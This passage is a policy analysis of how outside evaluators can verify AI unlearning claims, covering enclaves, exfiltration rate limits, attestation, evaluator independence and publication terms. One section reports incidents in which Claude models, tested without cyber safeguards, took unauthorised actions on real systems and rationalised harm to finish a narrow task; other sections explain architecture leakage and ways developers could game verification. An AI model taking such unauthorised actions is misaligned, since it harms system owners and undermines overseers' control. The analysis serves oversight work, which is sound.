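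On-site visits protect a developer's weights better than its confidential techniques. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that people can pass on some valuable techniques in a brief conversation or pick them up from a screen. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions from other industries, such as escorts, rooms for reading confidential documents, and temporary accounts that expire automatically. A team that only wants to run a recovery test can work in a separate room with a fine-tuning tool.

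A remote interface lets testers work without travelling or moving the weights, but it can reveal parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could use log-probabilities to work out architectural details such as the hidden dimension, which is how many numbers the model passes from one layer to the next.

The method works because a language model's last step multiplies a list of *h* numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for each possible next word. If *h* is 10,000 and there are 100,000 possible words, every list of 100,000 scores is a combination of the same 10,000 columns of the matrix, whatever the prompt. Someone who collects more than 10,000 full lists will find that only 10,000 of them are independent, which reveals *h*. (Log-probabilities differ from the scores by a constant for each prompt, which the attacker can correct for.) This reveals something about the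 last layer but not about the layers before it.

The developer can prevent this leak without interfering with a multiple-choice recovery test. The tester needs only the probabilities of the four answers, so the interface can return those and withhold the other 99,996.

Having the developer run outsiders' tests exposes the weights least, because no new person gets access to them. This arrangement is also the least independent, and it suits recovery tests poorly because testers need to change the settings after each failed attempt, as a skilled attacker would. If every change requires a new request, the developer can slow the work down without refusing to do it.

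### Would a secure enclave solve the problem?

A hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer's memory and processor. The developer sends it encrypted weights and the verifier sends it an encrypted test. The chip decrypts both inside the protected area, runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share. The verifier can't copy the weights and the developer can't read the test, even if one of them owns the machine.

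Enclaves are appealing because they protect both sides' secrets. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this kind of confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to keep a model private during remote tests. They rejected homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it, as far from ready for modern language models.

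The trials so far have been small. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tested an enclave with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, using a small public model in place of a commercial one. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that such tools probably need to become more efficient for large computations.

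An enclave for a frontier model would have to cover dozens of chips and encrypt the traffic between them, because no single chip could hold the model during full fine-tuning. Thiergart and colleagues also note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's main processor to keep their memory private, and that chip makers' guarantees exclude physical attacks. Current enclaves also can't stop someone from combining several permitted operations to extract data. *AI Security Priorities* proposes dedicated hardware to protect weights in national security settings where ordinary enclaves are not secure enough.

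For now, a regulator should treat an enclave as extra protection for weights that stay in the developer's building. It would be unwise to move a frontier model to a less secure site and rely on an enclave to protect it there.

### How long would it take to copy a model?

Frontier models are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy the weights if the developer limited how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce this limit, so that it still works if an attacker takes over the software.

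A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies one terabyte. At an outbound limit of 1 megabyte per second, copying it out would take one million seconds, or about 12 days.

Twelve days is less than half the Code's norm for an evaluation, which is 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days. In that time, 2.4 terabytes could leave through the connection, enough for two full copies of the weights, so the limit needs to be much lower.

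| Outbound limit | Time to copy one terabyte | Most that can leave in 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | Two full copies |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 24% of the model |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 2.4% of the model |

RAND's experts disagreed about limiting the rate of outgoing data. Some thought it an extremely useful safeguard that would barely hinder legitimate users, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to those users' work. A limit of 10 kilobytes per second would probably not hinder recovery tests much. The experts in the invented Article 92 case had 400 questions and planned 30 fine-tuning runs. If each question produces four probabilities of four bytes each, the results of all 30 runs would total 192 kilobytes and take about 19 seconds to send. Ten thousand written answers of two kilobytes each would take just over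 half an hour.

Activations are much larger. If a model has 100 layers and each passes on 16,000 two-byte numbers per token (a word or part of a word), a 1,000-token prompt produces 3.2 gigabytes of activations. Sending them out at 10 kilobytes per second would take almost four days, so the testers would have to analyse them where the model runs and send out only their findings. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this approach for any work that handles large amounts of data, but the testers' software then has to run on the developer's side.

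A thief could get around the limit in several ways. Someone with physical access could carry out a drive. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of one would halve the copying time, usually with some loss of quality, and using ten connections, each with its own limit, would cut the time to a tenth. The developer therefore needs a single limit on the total across all connections, along with guards and a record of how much data has left.

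The limit also doesn't protect small secrets. A training method may fit on a few pages. The add-on that some kinds of fine-tuning produce might be 200 megabytes, which would take under four minutes to copy out at 1 megabyte per second. The add-on is useless without the model, but someone who later stole the weights could use it to restore the dangerous knowledge at once. A written answer about how to modify a virus is even smaller, so someone has to check what the testers take out as well as how much.

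### Models that reached real systems during tests

A model with an internet connection can do damage by sending short commands, even if its weights stay where they are. This happened during outside testing in 2026.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without their cyber safeguards so that testers could measure what the models were able to do. The models reached the internet because an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic uses outside partners for some of these tests because they offer more varied scenarios and an independent assessment. Most of the test environments have no internet connection, and the testers tell the model so.

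On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, again without cyber safeguards. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the institute found that the model had not escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and had caused no real-world harm.

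Reuters reports that Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models for "several weeks" and its own evaluations only briefly. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training. Anthropic had resumed the outside tests by 31 August with new safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes new rules for outside testers, changes to containment and monitoring, and the transfer of 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

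A mistake in one test environment stopped outside cyber testing of Anthropic's unreleased models for weeks, including testing by evaluators who had presumably done nothing wrong. The pause was sensible, but it shows how easily outsiders can lose access. A law would need agreed rules for containing a model, so that a developer couldn't use one accident to keep all evaluators out indefinitely.

Anthropic blamed both the test environment and the models, which had rationalised what they were doing and been willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, it admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. An evaluator who receives a version without safeguards therefore can't rely on the developer's assurance that the model will behave, and should confirm that the environment is isolated before starting it.

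These incidents matter less for testing unlearning claims about biology. Testers can ask a model about viruses on a closed network without giving it tools, so even a badly behaved model has little opportunity to do harm. Cyber skills are harder to test safely because a realistic test gives the model something to break into. Fine-tuning a model to recover those skills would make good isolation even more important.

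### Lessons from chemical weapons inspections

Inspectors in other fields already have to look for something dangerous without learning a site's other secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a member state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in that state. The site might be a chemical plant with legitimate trade secrets or a military base with secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

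The treaty allows the inspected state to limit inspectors' access, under rules called "managed access". The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict sample analysis to testing for chemicals listed in the treaty or their breakdown products. It can also let inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern another way.

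Much of this would work for AI models. A fine-tuning tool can hide the architecture, as a cover hides equipment. An enclave can release only the scores on agreed topics, as a restricted analysis shows only whether listed chemicals are present. The duty to offer an alternative would be especially useful, because a developer that refused to provide a copy of the weights would have to offer an interface or a visit that allows the same test.

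The precedent is limited, though. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so managed access has little record in the disputes governments designed it for. States also agreed to these inspections by treaty, whereas an AI law might apply to companies based in a country that objects to it.

Inspecting a model also differs from inspecting a chemical plant. A recovery test needs the whole model, while a plant inspector can take a small sample that wouldn't let a thief rebuild the plant. A successful recovery test also produces a more dangerous model, whereas testing a chemical sample doesn't turn it into a weapon. An inspector can see that a plant is still there the next day, but would need attestation or a similar check to detect that a developer had swapped one model for another, which could take seconds.

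Hiding details from inspectors can also change the result of a test on a model, whereas putting a sheet over a machine does not change a sample taken from the next room. Deeb and Roger found that the result of a recovery test can depend on the fine-tuning settings, so a developer that hid most of them as trade secrets could make a failed unlearning method look successful. Rules for managed access to AI models would therefore need to list the settings that a developer may not hide, starting with the type of fine-tuning, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the number of steps.

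## Can a verifier know which model it tested and publish what it finds?

Suppose the invented developer has two versions of its model. In the first, unlearning really removed the virology knowledge but damaged the model so badly that nobody would buy it. The second still has the knowledge and works well. The developer could let the verifier test the first and sell customers the second.

No AI company is known to have submitted a different version of a model for safety testing than the one it released, but companies do sometimes submit special versions for other evaluations. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, in LMArena's public chatbot ranking and released a different version. LMArena later said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

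### Fingerprints, attestation and proofs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one weight changes the whole fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The developer can publish the fingerprint because it reveals nothing useful about the weights. Hashing a one-terabyte model at one gigabyte per second takes only about 17 minutes.

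Matching fingerprints show that two files are identical, but not what knowledge the model contains. A verifier with its own copy of the weights can compute the fingerprint itself, but one that tests the model on the developer's servers needs a reason to believe the fingerprint came from that model.

Attestation can provide that reason. The chip in a secure enclave computes a fingerprint of the program loaded into the enclave, then signs a statement containing that fingerprint with a key that only a genuine chip should have. The program can add the test results and a fingerprint of the weights it loaded to the statement. The verifier checks the signature using the chip maker's public records. It must also read the program's code, because the chip will also sign a statement about a program that reports false results.

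*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran ordinary benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a public model. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports that confidential computing slowed most typical queries by less than 7%. The slowdown could be larger when fine-tuning a frontier model, because the traffic between chips is encrypted.

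The developer usually owns the machine, though, and physical access makes attestation much easier to defeat. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues put a device costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the keys that sign attestations. A developer with such a key could forge an attestation for any model. Until chip makers fix this, the verifier should inspect the hardware or use machines in a third party's building.

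With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier doesn't have to trust the chip. The developer commits to its weights by publishing a suitable fingerprint of them. It then runs the model on a question and produces a proof that the committed weights gave the answer. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. But the developer has to see the question to produce the proof, whereas an enclave can hide the question from the developer.

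*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. If proving time grows in proportion to model size, a one-trillion-parameter model would need about 19 hours per question, or 320 days for the 400 questions in the Article 92 example. Each question can be proved separately, so 320 large enough machines could finish in a day. This is a rough extrapolation and newer systems may be faster, but a rich company could probably afford to prove a score on a question set of this size.

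Proving that a recovery test was run correctly is much harder, because the proof has to cover the training. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports taking about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At the same rate per parameter, one step on a one-trillion-parameter model would take almost three years. For now, attestation is the only one of these methods that could plausibly cover fine-tuning at that scale.

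### One check from start to finish

A test of the invented developer's claim could go like this:

1. The developer gives the verifier signed fingerprints of the model it sells and of the last version before unlearning. The verifier publishes both, with the date and the exact claim it will test.
2. An attested program loads the weights and compares their fingerprints with the published ones. The verifier supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include in its signed statement, so the developer can't reuse an old statement.
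3. The program runs the recovery test. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so each resulting model has a new fingerprint. The program records the starting fingerprint, the training data's fingerprint, the settings, the final fingerprint and the score.
4. The verifier names the tested fingerprint in its report.
5. After release, the verifier sends requests from ordinary customer accounts, each with a new random number. The server returns a signed statement naming the model that answered.

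The last step requires the developer to run its commercial service on attested machines. Apple has built something similar for Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from iPhones. A phone sends data only to servers whose attested software appears in a public log.

If the developer randomly sent 5% of requests to a different model, 100 checks would have about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of missing this. If it sent only 1%, the chance would be about 37%. For the checks to work, the developer must also be unable to recognise the verifier's accounts.

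Without attestation, the verifier can save some of the model's answers during the test and compare them statistically with what customers get. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used this kind of comparison to check 31 commercial services running Llama models against the weights Meta had published, and 11 gave detectably different answers. Such a test can show that something has changed, but the cause might be harmless.

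### Weekly updates and outside filters

The Code's normal evaluation period is 20 business days. A developer that updates its model every week will have replaced the tested version about four times before the evaluation ends. The fingerprints will no longer match, even if the updates have nothing to do with viruses.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically treat the finding as out of date once an important assumption fails. They would combine deep periodic assessments with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes.

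For unlearning, the developer could log the fingerprint of every update and let an attested program run a short recovery test on each. Che and colleagues often recovered much of the removed knowledge with a single training step, so even a short test could catch many failures. Small updates may not be harmless, because even training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking in *Deep Ignorance*.

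Compression causes a similar problem. Developers often store each weight with fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run, and the compressed file has a different fingerprint. Compression may also restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, after unlearning with methods designed to preserve their other abilities, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after compression to four bits per weight. The verifier should therefore test the compressed version if that's what customers use.

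A fingerprint of the weights doesn't cover filters or the rules by which Claude Fable 5 hands certain requests to a weaker model, because both sit outside the weights. An attested server could fingerprint the filters and rules too, but a developer has good reason to change them quickly when someone finds a new jailbreak, so that fingerprint could soon be out of date. Repeated testing from customer accounts is therefore more useful for checking robustness claims about filters. The weights' fingerprint does suit unlearning claims, because those claims are about what the weights contain.

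### Why weights can't show how they were made

Even a verifier with a perfect copy of the weights can't confirm a developer's claim that it followed a particular unlearning procedure, such as retraining the model without certain documents. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) explain why in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*.

Training moves the weights in small steps, each depending on the average effect of a batch of examples. Thudi and colleagues looked for batches that left out a given example but moved the weights in almost the same way as the batch that included it. A developer who found such a batch for every step could write a training record that omits the example but ends at nearly the same weights, so the weights would be consistent with training either with or without it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can make an auditable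 unlearning claim only about the algorithm it ran, and only if that algorithm allows outside scrutiny.

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) reply in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that at the checkpoints they examined, no other batch could produce exactly the same step. They also found that small errors grew during training into clearly different models. A verifier that insists on reproducing every step exactly, rather than nearly, might therefore catch a forged record. But it would need the record as well as the weights.

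A developer's records can also mislead a verifier. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents procedures that could pass either of two kinds of check while the model kept information from the data it was supposed to unlearn. In the first kind, people plant marked examples in the training data and later test whether the model still reacts to them. In the second, the verifier replays the developer's record of the unlearning.

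This research is mostly about deleting particular records, such as one person's data. A recovery test mostly avoids the problem because it measures what the model can do now, regardless of how it got that way. Once testers have made a serious effort to recover the virology knowledge, their result matters far more for safety than whether the developer used the procedure it described.

The test doesn't fully avoid the problem, since a better attack might succeed. It also supports a claim about training data only indirectly. A model may do badly on virology because the developer filtered the data well, or because the model learned little from the documents that slipped through. To check the filtering, the verifier would need records made during training, with fingerprints of the data and of intermediate versions of the model, so that it could rerun parts of the training.

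### Who controls the report?

A verifier that knows exactly which model it tested may still be unable to tell anyone the result. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations, that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed.

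Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said returning evaluators controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

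These replies still let companies largely decide what is confidential, which gives them considerable power. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A person with knowledge of past dealings said that the information companies want to protect can include what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. An unlearning method may well be a trade secret, but it is hard to see why a model's score after a recovery test would be one.

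A company can also influence a report without removing any facts. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said nothing important to their conclusions was lost, apart from the redactions. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an evaluators' letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

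On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with the research labs METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms are more informative than the September promises. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, starting in early December, which it says is not "employee-like". Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of non-public information. If the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, Transluce can say so. It will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

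Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction would seriously limit a report on unlearning, because the company usually hasn't released the version from before unlearning. The verifier might then have to leave out the score that shows how much knowledge there was to recover. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which helps with oversight but doesn't inform the public.

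*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which don't allow OpenAI to request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects the relationships to deepen. These limits matter more for a broad review of the company than for a recovery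 test, which mainly requires a model and a fine-tuning tool.

### Evaluators with other business

According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should be an embedded evaluator for a company with which they have other significant business. An evaluator that also has a large consulting contract with the company could lose that contract, as well as its evaluation fee, if its verdict is unwelcome. Accenture is the obvious example because it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work.

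Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also awkward because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which may be evidence of Goodfire's independence.

Working without pay removes one source of pressure. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI supplies the computing power and workspace. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. But an unpaid evaluator may still want the company to invite it back. OpenAI can also reject individual members of Transluce's team. It has legitimate reasons to screen people for security, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent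 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises this kind of control over the teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

Having a public authority appoint evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers would do more to address conflicts of interest than disclosure does. With disclosure, readers learn that a conflict exists but still have to guess whether it changed the verdict.

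### OpenAI's three dismissals

Evaluators often depend on employees to tell them which model versions exist and which tests the company has already run. In autumn 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how safely employees can share this information.

On 1 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information outside its procedures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that some of the alleged misconduct involved an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The three were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had all publicly expressed concern about AI safety.

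They disputed the dismissals in an open letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* gives both accounts. According to the letter, Korbak spoke with outside evaluators to build trust during the Hugging Face investigation and believed that company policy allowed it. The letter says Balesni was trying to keep advanced models' reasoning open to monitoring, and that he coordinated with board members and executives and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

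Wang wrote separately that OpenAI told her she had lost her job for accessing an executive's email inbox. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. She also said that when she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive immediately. All three denied leaking information to The Information about OpenAI's newer, harder-to-monitor models.

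OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising them. It did not publish the evidence, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because nobody outside the investigation knows exactly what conduct OpenAI considered unacceptable. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could meet this modest request without discussing the three cases.

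The November terms provide some of those rules, but they are fairly restrictive. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who knew that the company had privately recovered "unlearned" knowledge would probably hesitate to contact Apollo under that rule.

### How EU experts compare with medicines experts

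The European Commission, not the developer, chooses the experts for an Article 92 evaluation, but its independence rules are looser than those of the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Uuk compared the EMA's policy with the Commission's draft, while the table uses the final text.

| | European Commission's AI experts | EMA's experts, as Uuk describes the rules |
|---|---|---|
| How far back | At least 12 months for contracts | Three years for employment in the industry |
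| Which ties | Contracts with any AI provider, and shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources | Employment, consultancy and strategic advice, including unpaid roles and company lectures |
| Effect of a past tie | The Commission takes it into account | The EMA restricts the expert's role |
| Declaration of interests | Compulsory, but the article on experts doesn't mention publication | Compulsory and public |

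Uuk's temporary relaxation of the rules on past ties seems sensible, because working at an AI company can make someone a better evaluator. He also wanted to ban experts from working for AI providers for 12 months after an appointment, so that they wouldn't go easy on a future employer. The final regulation requires independence only during the appointment, so an expert could apparently join the company soon after clearing its model. Barring experts from taking a job there afterward would shrink the pool of experts less than excluding people who have already worked there.

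The Commission's experts have less freedom to publish than Transluce, even though their appointments are more independent. EU law bars them from disclosing business secrets and other confidential information. Uuk asked the Commission to require itself to publish a redacted summary of each evaluation, but it didn't add that requirement. An expert who found that a developer's unlearning claim was false might therefore have to rely on the Commission to tell the public.

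### What can a verifier safely publish?

Much of the information in a recovery test is useful to readers without being useful to an attacker. In the invented case, the model scored 80% before unlearning, 26% afterwards and 75% after fine-tuning on other facts, so the recovery fraction was 91%. A public notice could look like this:

| Part of the notice | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Claim | The developer's exact words, and where and when it made them |
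| Model | The fingerprints, and whether the verifier confirmed that customers get the tested version |
| Access | Fine-tuning and activations on the developer's servers for 20 business days, with any requests the developer refused |
| Tests | 400 questions and 30 fine-tuning runs, with training facts kept separate from test facts |
| Verdict | The claim is false: the recovery fraction was 91% |
| Withheld | The questions, the training data and the most effective settings, with who required each omission and why |
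| Validity | The verdict applies to this fingerprint and lapses when the model changes |

The questions must stay secret to be reusable, and publishing the training data and best settings could help someone who had stolen the weights. A regulator or another accredited verifier should still receive all of this so that someone can check the verdict. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar split, with a summary or redacted report for the public and a full report for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. They would also let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

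Publishing the verdict can be dangerous for a short time if customers can fine-tune the model through a hosted service, because they would learn that an attack is worth trying. In that case, the developer should get time to restrict the service first. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI, in its September principles, asks for time to fix findings before publication. If customers can't fine-tune the model and prompts don't bring the knowledge back, there is much less reason to wait, and the developer needs only an afternoon to withdraw a false claim.

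A developer could also commission several tests and allow only the flattering one to be published. Publishing the claim, the fingerprints and an expected report date before testing begins makes this harder, because readers will notice if no report follows. The contract should let the verifier announce that a test ended without a publishable result and say whether the developer's restrictions were the reason.
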